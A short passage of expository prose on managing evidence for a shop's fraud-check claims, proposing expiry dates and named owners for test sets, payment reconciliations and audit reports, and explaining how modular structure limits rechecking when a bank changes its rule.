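Evidence should also expire after a set time, even if nothing seems to have happened, because fraudsters learn and suppliers sometimes forget to announce changes. The shop could allow 90 days for the shared test set and one day for the comparison of bank payments with orders. An audit report comes with its own end date. The exact lengths are a matter of judgment, but each item should have an expiry date and a named person who has to renew it. If that person doesn't renew it in time, the claim that depends on it should automatically become undecided.

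The modules limit how much work each change causes. When the bank changes its rule, the shop can follow the connections from the bank's guarantee to the claims that rely on it and recheck only those. It still has to rerun part of the shared test set through all the layers, because the new rule may miss the same attempts as the refund check.
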